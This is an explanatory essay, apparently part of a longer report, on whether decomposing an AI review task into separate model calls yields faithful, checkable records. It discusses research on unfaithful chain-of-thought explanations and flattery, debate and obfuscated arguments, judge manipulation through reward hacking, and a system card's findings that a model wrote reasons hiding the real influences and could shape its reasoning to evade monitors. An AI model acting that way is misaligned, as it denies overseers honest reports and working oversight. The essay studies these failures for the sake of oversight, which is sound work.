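A quality call in the trial reviewer returns a grade and a reason. Under Premise 2, an assessor can treat the reason as the explanation of the grade. She may be wrong to do so even if the call can do little unseen reasoning, because a model can reach a grade in one short step and then state in clear English a reason other than the one it used.

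A record is *readable* if a person can follow it. A model call that assesses trial quality might give a trial a low grade and write that there are some concerns about the data. A reader would understand this comment but couldn't use it to reach the grade or dispute it.

A record is *informative* if it contains the considerations that would lead a person to the same result. If the record shows that 62 of 200 patients dropped out, most of them from the drug group, a doctor could arrive at the low grade herself. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) call this property coverage when it applies to a model's chain of thought, and distinguish it from legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning.

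Later steps *depend on* a record if changing it changes their output. The clearest example in the trial reviewer is the table. If someone edits the blood pressure column to show no effect from the drug, the final call should write a different conclusion, because it doesn't have access to the reports.

The explanation that cites the 62 dropouts might fail this last test. If the grade really came from the manufacturer's name, as in the illustration of premise 2, changing 62 to 2 and rerunning the call would still give a low grade. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) would call this explanation *incomplete* because it omits something that influenced the answer, and *unsound* because it cites something that did not.

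*Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model's decision depends on a checklist or rubric it wrote first. The researchers edit the checklist so that it implies a different correct decision, and leave the original input unchanged. If the model keeps its old decision, it is working from the input and not the checklist. The agency can't run this test on its current quality calls, because the model writes the grade and the reason in one answer. It would have to split the work into two calls, one that lists a trial's faults and one that grades the trial from that list alone.

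### Why separate calls should help

Suppose an official writes in the review request that she expects the drug to prove safe. If one call did the whole review, the model would have her remark in its context while it read every report. The remark might make the model more likely to choose the week 12 reading over the week 24 one, and the written reasoning might mention only the reports.

The text that a call receives is its *context*. The official's remark is not in the context of any extraction call, so it can't influence the answers. An assessor can confirm this by reading the prompts, without relying on the model's account of its reasons.

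Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested the idea at Anthropic in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. Their model was built on the same base as Claude 1.3, which is now several generations old. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four sets. HotpotQA questions require several facts, StrategyQA questions have intermediate steps that the solver must infer, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA collects questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

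The model answered the questions in three ways:

- **Chain of thought.** The model reasons step by step in a single call and then answers.
- **Decomposition in one context.** The model writes subquestions and answers them, still in a single call. Asked whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, it asks itself when each band formed, answers 1996 and 2004, and chooses "yes".
- **Separate contexts**, which the paper calls factored decomposition. One call writes a list of subquestions, and a fresh call answers each of them without seeing the original question. The model then fills in the answers and revises the list until it needs nothing more. A last call receives the original question with the collected answers.

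| Measure | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that changed after corruption (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Sensitivity to truncation (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy change under biased prompts (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Separate contexts did best on every measure of faithfulness but lowered accuracy by about four points. However, each measure has gaps.

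To corrupt the reasoning, the team had the model insert a mistake into one step, rewrite the later steps, and answer again. They did this at three places in each piece of reasoning. With chain of thought, the final answer stayed the same more than 90 per cent of the time, so the model was apparently making little use of what it had written. From reading samples, the team judged that over two-thirds of the corruptions should almost certainly have changed the answer. Because the rest may have been harmless, they concluded that the figures understate the model's sensitivity. But the same estimate also implies that the model often ignored mistakes that mattered. If it holds for separate contexts, at least about half of the mistakes that should have changed the answer there did not. When an answer does change, this shows only that the text had some influence, and something unwritten may have affected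 the answer too.

The truncation test cuts the reasoning off after each step and checks whether the model already gives its final answer. A high score means that the model needed most of its reasoning to reach that answer. A low score is harder to interpret, because a model that ignores its reasoning looks the same as one that needs only the first step to answer an easy question.

The figure for biased prompts is an average of two tests with quite different results. In one, the user suggests a wrong answer and asks what the model thinks. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points with chain of thought, 29.1 with decomposition in one context and 9.2 with separate contexts. The samples of reasoning that the team read never mentioned the suggestion. In the other test, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt is "A". Accuracy changed by −1.2, −2.8 and +2.1 points respectively, and the team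 suspects that the gain is noise. So the advantage of separate contexts comes almost entirely from the first test. Both tests also measure only biases that the researchers planted, so they can't reveal others.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tested for flattery, using questions in which the user first describes their own views, and counted how often the model disagreed with the user. A model with no tendency to flatter would disagree half the time. With separate contexts the model disagreed in 14.7 per cent of cases, against 4.7 for chain of thought and 5.2 for decomposition in one context. They did not count this as further support, because the model had openly reasoned about what the user would like to hear, so its reasoning was not hiding the influence. With separate contexts it probably flattered less because it failed to write subquestions from which it could infer the user's views.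 The result is still useful to the agency, which wants to keep the official's hopes out of its extraction calls, whatever the mechanism.

The experiment covers one old model and four sets of multiple-choice questions, and nobody had independent access to the model's actual reasoning. Still, it is good evidence that keeping a remark out of a call's context removes much of the remark's effect. The remaining 9.2 points may have come from the calls that still had the remark in their context, those that wrote the subquestions and gave the final answer.

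### A slanted list of honest questions

The trial reviewer's developers wrote its five questions in advance. Suppose instead that a model drafts them after reading the request, including the official's remark that she expects the drug to be safe. For the question about harm, it writes, "How many patients had a serious side effect that the investigators attributed to the drug?"

Suppose that across the 200 trials, 20,000 patients received the drug and another 20,000 received a placebo. Of these, 600 patients on the drug and 400 on the placebo became seriously ill. The investigators, who had to judge each case individually, blamed the drug for 60 of the 600 and attributed the rest to age or existing disease.

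The extraction calls answer the drafted question correctly, and the table shows a total of 60. The final call's answer is that the drug causes serious side effects in 3 out of 1,000 patients. If the question had covered all serious illnesses in both groups, the table would have shown 30 per 1,000 on the drug and 20 per 1,000 on the placebo. The difference of 10 per 1,000 is more than three times the final call's figure.

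An assessor who checks the cells against the reports will find every number correct and every quotation genuine. The conclusion also passes the dependence test, since editing the table would change it. The extraction calls never saw the official's remark, so the separation worked as intended, but the remark still slanted the review by influencing the choice of question. The assessor can see this only if the scaffold stores what the drafting call received, and even then she has to suspect that the question was slanted. She could have the model draft the list twice, with and without the remark, and compare the results. It is safer to fix the list before anyone with a stake in the answer has commented.

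Luo and colleagues point out this weakness, explaining that separate contexts may not be enough because the model still sees the full input when it chooses its subquestions. They re-implemented the method on three models from 2026, using 100 questions that invite social stereotypes. One question describes two women on a panel, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and asks which of them knew her material. The researchers changed one detail of a question at a time, sampled 30 answers to each version, and measured how far the answers shifted. They then correlated the shift with how often the model's explanations cited that detail as a reason for the answer. A correlation of 1 would mean that the explanations cited details in proportion to their real influence.

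| Model | Ordinary prompting | Separate contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.825 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.781 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 | 0.717 |

All three models improved a little, but the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. For Qwen3.5-27B, the ranges are 0.54 to 0.94 and 0.60 to 0.95. On that model, the researchers also counted details that influenced answers much more than the explanations indicated, and found 12 with ordinary prompting and at least as many with separate contexts. A second measure, of how much an explanation helps another model predict the answers to altered questions, rose slightly for the two Qwen models and fell from 0.102 to 0.027 for Gemma.

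These results look much weaker than those from 2023, though the models, questions and measures are too different for a direct comparison. One plausible reason is that the user's suggestion in 2023 was separate from the question and so was easy to leave out, whereas the wheelchair is one of the facts of the case, and a subquestion about the panel can include it. Trial reports are more like the wheelchair case. A report names its sponsor and usually opens with an abstract in which the investigators present their results as they want readers to see them. Every extraction call receives both, so separate calls keep the official's hopes from influencing the trial reviewer but don't remove the investigators' influence.

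Luo and colleagues propose a method that addresses this more directly. The model answers once and explains itself. A helper model lists the details that the explanation doesn't credit and deletes them from the question, and the main model answers the shortened version in a fresh context. For example, if the explanation for a quality grade never mentions the manufacturer, the scaffold removes the manufacturer's name and asks for the grade again. On Qwen3.5-27B this cut the number of hidden influences from 12 to 6. It didn't reduce the number on the smaller Qwen model, which credited different details each time it answered, so each run deleted something different. The method also can't tell when an explanation cites a detail that had no effect, and it depends on the helper model to read explanations correctly.

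### What the next call does with the text

The last call of a scaffold receives the answers from the earlier calls, but nothing forces the model to use them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the subanswers sometimes supported more than one of the choices. The model picked one anyway, often correctly, without discussing why, so the record omitted the step that decided the answer. The same problem could arise for the trial reviewer when large trials show a small benefit and small trials show a large one. An assessor should check whether the conclusion explains how the model weighed the two sets of results.

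The opposite can also happen, where a model depends on the text it receives far too much. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, had copies of a small model answer questions independently. They then gave one copy another's message and let it revise its own answer. To separate the effect of the message from that of a second try, they also let the model revise with no message at all. These are the results for medical exam questions, in cases where one copy was right and the other wrong:

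| What the model received | Wrong answers it corrected (%) | Right answers it kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 6.9 | 98.3 |
| The other copy's answer | 38.8 | 80.2 |
| The other copy's answer and reasoning | 80.2 | 42.2 |

When the message included full reasoning, the model was far more likely to adopt a correct answer, and also far more likely to give up a correct one. Both rates rose on all four sets of questions. Telling the model to verify the message in a structured way made it keep more of its own answers, both right and wrong. Passing the reasons along therefore gives the text more influence on the next step, but the next step does not reliably distinguish good reasons from bad ones.

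The later model may not use the reasons at all. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) kept a model's task and evidence fixed and varied only the message it received from an earlier model. A wrong message overturned up to 32 per cent of otherwise correct answers. In 94 per cent of the harmful cases audited, the model had copied the specific wrong answer. In the trial reviewer, a quality call might likewise take the number from a cell and ignore the supporting sentence. The agency could test this by giving the call the right numbers with supporting sentences from a different trial. If the grades stay the same, only human readers are using the sentences.

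There are also commercial reasons to leave the explanations out. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) argues that a message between models should carry only what a later model needs in order to act, without summarising the sender's reasoning. The researchers report large savings in text with little loss of performance. An agency could follow this advice and still store the reasons in a file for assessors. But no later call would use those reasons, so a mistake in them would have no noticeable consequences, and records of this kind are the most likely to be wrong.

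### Rewording the messages

The agency could apply the paraphrase test to the trial reviewer by having a second model reword every supporting sentence and comparing the grades before and after.

A drop in performance after rewording has several possible causes. *Despite Instructions* (2026) reports one case in which rewording messages between agents cut correct decisions from 158 to 72 out of 160, but 45 of the 160 rewrites had also changed a fact. The scaffold can also be at fault. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested reworded requests on an agent whose scaffold tracked which steps were complete. The scaffold's matching code misread some of the new phrasings and reported that an outstanding step was already done or blocked, so the agent skipped it. The model interpreted the same phrasing correctly when it read it directly, without the scaffold's notes. The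 trial reviewer could fail in a similar way if the program that fills the table expects "mm Hg" and gets "millimetres of mercury".

So the agency needs two controls. A program should check that every number survives the rewording, which is easy with messages this short. The agency should also rerun the quality calls on the original wording, because a model can give different answers to the same text. Suppose a plain rerun changes 6 of the 200 grades. If rewording changes 7, the original wording has no important effect on the grades. If it changes 40, something in the phrasing influences them, and the agency should find out what. The cause may be harmless. "Only 12 patients dropped out" and "12 patients dropped out" contain the same number, but the first includes an opinion that a paraphrase can easily lose.

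Rewording the text can't reveal a false reason that is stated plainly. If the quality call's output gives the dropouts as the reason when the manufacturer's name was the cause, the reworded output will give the same false reason just as clearly.

### When models write less

The quality of the record also depends on how much of its reasoning a model writes down, which can vary between models. OpenAI measures this with a set of tests that Guan and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability* in December 2025. A model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, has to answer a question about what the first one did. The monitor may see the chain of thought, the actions and final output, or all of these.

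The tests ask three kinds of question:

- whether a change that the researchers made to the task, such as adding a hint, influenced the answer;
- which steps the model took, on problems that have only a few possible solutions;
- whether the output has some property that the researchers can measure independently, such as cheating on a coding task.

The score combines how often the monitor detects the property when it is present and how often it correctly reports that it is absent.

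According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor in this sense than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arises because Astra writes shorter reasoning that often leaves out the evidence the monitor needs, and sometimes writes almost none. In several tests the gap largely closes when both models write more, but it remains in two, one of which uses health questions built around a patient's opinion. In that test, the researchers' change shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a reason that looked independent of the change. The problem in the earlier example of the manufacturer's name and the dropouts thus also occurs in one of the most capable models available.

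When the monitor saw only actions and final outputs, however, it did better with Astra than with Sol. OpenAI attributes part of this to monitor errors and other flaws in the tests. But on the health questions that included a patient's opinion, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion's influence more often than Sol's did, which OpenAI considers a real improvement. This matters for a scaffold because it passes on answers and may discard the reasoning behind them. When the monitor saw all the text, it still did worse with Astra at most lengths.

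OpenAI also found that Astra can shape its written reasoning when instructed to far better than earlier models could. The company stresses that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them, and that Astra otherwise followed safety restrictions more often than Sol. Still, its *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

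Separate calls partly solve this problem, because an assessor can check what each call received without trusting anything the model wrote. But they don't explain why a call chose week 12 over week 24, and if a newer model writes less before it answers, the agency will have even less evidence of its reasoning. The agency can adapt OpenAI's first kind of question to test how well its own record shows what influenced the model. It would swap the manufacturers' names in half of the reports, then mix the trials whose grades changed with trials whose grades didn't. An assessor would read the stated reasons and try to identify which grades the name had influenced. If she does no better than guessing, the agency should stop citing those reasons in its safety case. It should repeat the test whenever the provider replaces the model.

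## Whether sound steps add up to a sound result

Even if the trial reviewer's calls do little unseen work and the reasons in the record are the real ones, its conclusion can still be wrong. Premise 3, that sound steps make a sound whole, depends on how the steps fit together.

Longer tasks are more likely to contain a mistake, even when each step is reliable. If a task takes s steps, each step is correct with probability p, mistakes in different steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the result, then the result is correct with probability pˢ. When each step is correct 99 per cent of the time, a ten-step task succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, a 100-step task about 37 per cent, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

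The trial reviewer makes 1,021 calls, so if each call is right 99 per cent of the time, it would make about ten mistakes per review and almost never finish one without a mistake. Even so, an average over 200 trials barely changes if ten of the 1,000 cells in the table are slightly off. But if each call started from the previous call's result, one early mistake could make every later result wrong. Developers can therefore try to make the steps nearly perfect, or arrange them so that a few mistakes do little harm.

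### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried to make the steps nearly perfect. Their system, MAKER, plays the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 discs take 1,048,575. The team chose the puzzle because one wrong move spoils the rest, and because in earlier tests leading models could solve it with five or six discs but almost never with many more.

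MAKER's scaffold works as follows:

1. Each call makes a single move. It receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs, and returns the next move and the new position.
2. The scaffold asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other.
3. If an answer is too long or in the wrong format, the scaffold discards it and asks again.

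The gain from voting is easy to calculate. Suppose a single answer is right 99 per cent of the time and k is 3. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer three ahead, and swap the right and wrong votes throughout, so that the wrong answer wins by three. The original sequence has exactly three more right votes than wrong ones, which makes it 99³ times as likely as its mirror image. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so the odds that the right answer wins are 99³ to 1, or 970,299 to 1. In general the odds are (p/(1−p))ᵏ to 1, and the probability that all s steps come out right is

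(1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵏ)^(−s)

This assumes that all the wrong votes go to one rival answer, which is the worst case. For the 20-disc puzzle with p = 0.99, the formula gives:

| Lead required (k) | Odds that one move is right | Expected wrong moves | Chance of no wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | 10,486 | practically zero |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 1.08 | 34% |
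| 4 | about 96 million to 1 | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the required lead by one vote multiplies the odds of choosing the right move by 99, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. At k = 4, the scaffold needs about four votes per move, or roughly 4.3 million calls for the whole puzzle.

The calculation also explains why MAKER asks for only one move per call. If each call made 1,000 moves, only one answer in about 23,000 would be right throughout. Nearly all the wrong answers would differ from one another, and the scaffold would have to make tens of thousands of calls before any answer took a clear lead. Meyerson and colleagues estimate the expected cost at about

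c·s·k / (p^(m−1)·(2p−1))

where m is the number of moves per call and c is the price of generating one move. The term p^(m−1) shrinks exponentially as m grows, so the cost rises exponentially. At p = 0.99 it raises the cost by 9 per cent for ten moves per call, by a factor of 2.7 for 100 moves, and by a factor of about 23,000 for 1,000.

Voting helps only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. Suppose a trial report gives blood pressure at week 12 and week 24, the agency wants week 24, and the model picks week 12 in 60 per cent of its attempts and week 24 in the rest. If an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, week 12 wins 77 per cent of the time. If it needs a ten-vote lead, week 12 wins 98 per cent of the time, and the wrong figure looks well supported.

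### What the run tested

Before the full run, the team tested several models on random moves and chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that was the cheapest commercial model for the reliability they wanted. It got roughly one short answer in 1,000 wrong. At that error rate, the formula gives a 35 per cent chance of a perfect run with k = 2 and a 99.9 per cent chance with k = 3. The team used k = 3, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

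Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the discs on each peg from bottom to top, but in the wrong answers the model read one peg from the wrong end and took disc 14 to be on top instead of disc 2. It then moved disc 13 onto that peg, adding it at one end of the list in some answers and at the other end in others. The scaffold counted these as two different answers, which split the votes for the wrong move.

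Discarding bad answers mattered mostly for moves like this one. About 10 per cent of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, but such long answers were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate. But they clustered on particular moves. When a lenient program repaired badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than independent mistakes would explain. The strict rules for discarding answers reduced that number. The formula assumes independent errors, so correlated errors can invalidate it.

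The run is strong evidence that a scaffold can make a model follow instructions reliably for a very long time. It is much weaker evidence for harder work, for three reasons. First, every call included a strategy that determined every move: on every other turn, move the smallest disc one peg clockwise, and on the remaining turns, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. A few lines of ordinary code could follow that rule. Second, the puzzle's rules define a move, so the steps were given in advance, and the team knew the right answer to each one, so they could measure p before paying for the full run. Third, two answers agreed only if the move and the resulting position were exactly the same.

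Meyerson and colleagues separate execution, which is carrying out a plan, from insight, which is finding one, and claim success only for execution. In a preliminary experiment, the model also had to split the task itself, with votes on both the split and the answers. Once k was large enough, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and 95 per cent of those with six digits. That is a step towards insight, but each multiplication has one right answer that anyone can check.

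In the trial reviewer, exact matching would work for the number of patients who took part. It wouldn't work for the reasons behind a quality grade, because two calls could make the same criticism in different words. The developers would need another model to decide whether the answers agree, and the formula would not account for that model's mistakes.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

For most questions, somebody has to decide what the steps are. Ought (2020) tested whether a group of people could judge an argument when each person saw only one step of it.

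The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then wrote supporting subclaims and backed each with quotes from the review. A different expert added quotes that undermined the argument. Some judges saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if every step did.

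| What the judges saw | Accepted claims that were true (%) | True claims accepted (%) | Verdicts that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100 | 8 | 55 |
| The claim and quotes | 82 | 36 | 65 |
| The claim, subclaims and quotes, one step at a time | 91 | 42 | 69 |

The 100 per cent in the first row comes from only two accepted claims. Breaking the argument into steps helped, but someone who called every claim false would have been right about half the time. The researchers also chose each row's rule for combining judgments after seeing the data. The rule for the last row required nearly the lowest estimate for a step to exceed 23 per cent. Under a more ordinary rule, which required the 25th percentile of the estimates to exceed 50 per cent, only 60 per cent of the accepted claims were true and 59 per cent of the verdicts were right. With 49 arguments, Ought could not tell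 whether two levels worked better than one.

Under the more ordinary rule, nine false claims passed. In eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence, and in eight the individual steps were too complicated. One argument was meant to show that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. Its subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the political statements and was excited that the film was spreading. Both seem to support the claim, but the reviewer was pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotes and no quote from the review could show what the argument left out.

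Another false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats". A reader of the whole review would have known that they were immature adults, since one had a college degree. But the evidence was spread over some 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal quote had room for about 200. Ought estimates that a quote like this, read alone, can make a false claim look more than 60 per cent likely when the full text would put it below 10 per cent.

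Twelve true claims failed, half of them because the evidence was indirect. For example, a critic can praise a film over two paragraphs without any single sentence showing that the review is positive. Ought expected larger arguments to capture more of such evidence, but it had not yet tested that or its other proposed remedies. The judges also tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50 per cent for most steps, even when the claim was false, so a larger panel would not have removed the bias.

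These judges were mostly doing what a reader of the trial reviewer's record would do. That reader could just as easily miss the duplicate publications, since none of the five questions covers them.

### A flaw that nobody can find

In Ought's experiment, nobody was systematically trying to exploit the judges' blind spots. Debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, has to work even when one side tries to. Two AI systems argue for different answers before a judge who can't follow the whole argument. At each stage, one system picks the weakest part of the other's argument, and the other breaks that part into smaller ones, until the judge can settle a single small question. Irving, Christiano and Amodei hoped that a judge would need to examine only one path through an enormous argument, because a capable opponent would direct the judge to the flaw.

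In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that experiments with people had cast doubt on this hope. On physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. Quick tests prove that it has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater can still argue that it has none by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could say which would be well on the way to finding the factors. If the judge asks for more detail, the debater keeps splitting each range in two. Almost every small range that anyone checks contains no factor.

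Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is a much harder problem than testing for primes. They found the physics arguments harder to tell from honest ones. To build such an argument, a debater picks a subclaim that an honest person might make, and that is probably true if the answer is right but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts it and repeats the process. After enough rounds, either the answer was right or the argument includes enough false but reasonable-sounding claims to support it. The debater does not need to know which ones are false.

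The honest arguments that the researchers wrote out were also long, and a single error could undermine them. Some had about 30 parts before they were half finished. To side with the honest debater on the smallest questions, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable. They concluded that people can trust a large argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or if only a large number of flaws would undermine it. They also believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

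The problem affects any system whose users check only a sample of a long record. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 steps and one is false, a reader who checks 50 at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding the false step.

### How much one false step can change

Researchers have since looked for debate rules that prevent obfuscation. In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the debaters write out the entire argument in steps that a person can judge, instead of expanding only the disputed parts. An honest debater can then always win with reasonable effort. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument broken into such steps may be far too long to write out, even when the AI's own reasoning was short.

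*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to step-by-step arguments but changes the opponent's role. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether that probability is too high or too low. The further off the probability is, the larger the prover's reward.

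Suppose she has hidden one false subclaim among ten and doesn't know which it is. The estimator can give each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever one she picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, it will be off by 0.01. She gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't find.

Some honest arguments lose too, because the estimator can give low probabilities to many subclaims, and an argument that needs all of them will then fail. The prover can count on winning only with a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. This must hold for every ε and however the errors are related. The method also limits the number of subclaims, because the bound on the estimator's work contains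 the factor q·2³ᑫ for q subclaims per round, which is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten. The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds on average over many questions. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained an error, which three of the researchers later found and fixed by changing the definition of stability.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler rule with a guarantee for each individual question. The opponent either wins the debate by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, or picks a subclaim at random for closer examination. He doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

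To measure the sensitivity, he gives every subclaim a weight of zero or more, making the total as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. This minimum total is the *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ because it matches the stability measure of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. If he then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is wrong.

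Suppose the trial reviewer concludes that the drug works whenever most of the 200 reports favour it, and its table lists 134 favourable reports. The conclusion is wrong only if at least 34 of these are misclassified, which would leave 100 or fewer. Each favourable report gets a weight of 1/34, so ρ is 134/34, or about 3.9. If the conclusion is wrong, an assessor who checks ten favourable reports at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding an error.

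If the table lists 101 favourable reports, one misclassified report would overturn the conclusion. Every favourable report gets a weight of 1, so ρ is 101, and an assessor who made the same ten checks would have only a 10 per cent chance of finding a single error. To be sure of finding it, the assessor would have to check all 101. The record is as readable as in the first case and each extraction is as reliable, but spot checks give good grounds for confidence in the first conclusion and almost none in the second.

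Real reviews usually give large trials more weight, so the assessor should be more likely to check those trials. If one trial could reverse the conclusion by itself, the assessor should always check it. The agency can find such trials by removing one row of the table at a time and recalculating the result.

In longer arguments the chance of catching an error falls with every level. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, one pass catches a false conclusion with a probability of at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, and the opponent needs about 3,100 passes for a 95 per cent chance. That is still far fewer than the 9.5 billion small questions needed to check everything if each claim has 99 subclaims. Li and colleagues also prove that, for arguments in which everything depends on every step, no method can do fundamentally better if it can learn about human judgments only by asking for them. This result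 makes precise the concern that Barnes and Christiano raised.

These results assume that the judge answers the smallest questions correctly. A developer can't take that for granted, because a debater may learn to manipulate the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debate to train models on feedback from an AI judge, found in preliminary experiments that the critic quickly began to win by writing long answers that exploited the judge's preference for length. The researchers had to restrict the critic's messages, and they expect such training to lead to judge manipulation by default without restrictions.

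They also assume that everyone has agreed on a correct rule for combining the subclaims, so that true subclaims always lead to a true conclusion. That assumption is a large part of premise 3. With duplicate publications, each cell is right but the rule is wrong, so checking cells won't reveal the problem. In the debates that Barnes and Christiano ran, a debater could also challenge whether the answers, if true, supported the conclusion. The agency could add this question to its scaffold, but Ought asked its judges nearly the same question about the main claims, and they often failed to notice what was missing.

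### Harmless parts, harmful whole

A system's output can also be accurate and still do harm. Meyerson and colleagues expect small steps to make AI systems safer, because developers can strictly limit the information and actions available to each call, and separate calls have fewer chances to collude, though their run did not test this. But when a call includes only a fragment of a task, the model can't identify the fragment's purpose.

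Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt pointed out in 2024 that models judged safe individually can still produce something harmful when somebody combines their outputs.

A privacy breach is a simple example. Suppose the agency extends the trial reviewer with questions about the hospital, the dates of treatment, the patients' ages and any unusual conditions. No single answer identifies anyone, but in a small trial the four together might point to one person. A reader who approved each answer separately would have made no mistake. The remedy is to examine the assembled table and ask who will receive it and for what purpose. A safety case that covers only the individual calls is therefore incomplete.

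The narrow context that kept the official's hopes out of the extraction calls also prevents those calls from detecting misuse. Developers can't expect individual calls to refuse a task whose harm is apparent only from the whole, so a person or a call that sees the full request has to check for misuse where the parts are combined.

### Finding the call that holds the difficulty

For the trial reviewer, premise 3 depends largely on the last model call, which has to interpret the table and the grades when large trials disagree with small ones, or when the most favourable results come from the weakest studies. The 1,000 extractions are easier to read and check, but they may have little effect on whether the conclusion is right.

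The agency can measure this by replacing parts of the system with experts. Suppose it has 100 past reviews whose conclusions are well established. It runs the system as usual, then with a table that experts filled in, and then with expert grades as well, so that only the last call is left to the model. The results might look like this:

| What the experts supplied | Wrong conclusions in 100 reviews |
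|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 |
| The table | 10 |
| The table and the grades | 9 |

In this case, perfect extraction would prevent only two of the 12 errors, so an assessor who only compared cells with reports would miss the source of most of them. Nine of the errors would remain even if every earlier step were right.

Small steps would also lose most of their statistical advantage. Each review yields only one conclusion to check, so the agency would again need about 300 error-free reviews, as it would for a single opaque model.

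One response is to have a short program, instead of the model, average the blood pressure changes, weighting each trial by its number of patients. If the program and the last call agree in nearly every review, the agency can use the program, and any statistician can examine its method. Where they disagree, the difference is the judgement the call was adding.

The developers could try to split that judgement into further calls, such as whether small trials show larger effects than big ones and whether the result holds without the lowest-graded trials. These calls may capture only part of the judgement. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident about far more questions than they could settle with an argument that a layperson can check step by step. Some of an experienced reviewer's confidence may be of this kind, because it comes from having seen many trials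 turn out to be wrong.

The agency can still test the last call more easily than the whole system, because that call doesn't take the reports as input. The developers can write a program that simulates 200 trials of a made-up drug with a known effect, some of them small or badly run, and fills in the table. The program can easily produce thousands of such tables, each with a known right answer. But the tables contain only the problems that the developers thought of. If none of their five questions covers duplicate publication, their simulated trials probably won't include it either.

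## Whether copies of one model can check each other

However well the developers divide up the task, some mistakes will remain, so they can add calls that check other calls. For each cell in the trial reviewer's table, for example, another call could receive the report, the question and the proposed answer, and accept or reject the answer. If one checker misses 5 per cent of the wrong answers, two would miss only 5 per cent of 5 per cent, or one wrong answer in 400, provided they fail independently. But both checkers would be the same model that wrote the answers, so they may miss the same mistakes.

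Let p be the share of wrong answers that each checker misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses. If ρ is 0, knowing that one checker missed an error tells you nothing about the other. If ρ is 1, they always miss the same errors. The share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1−p)

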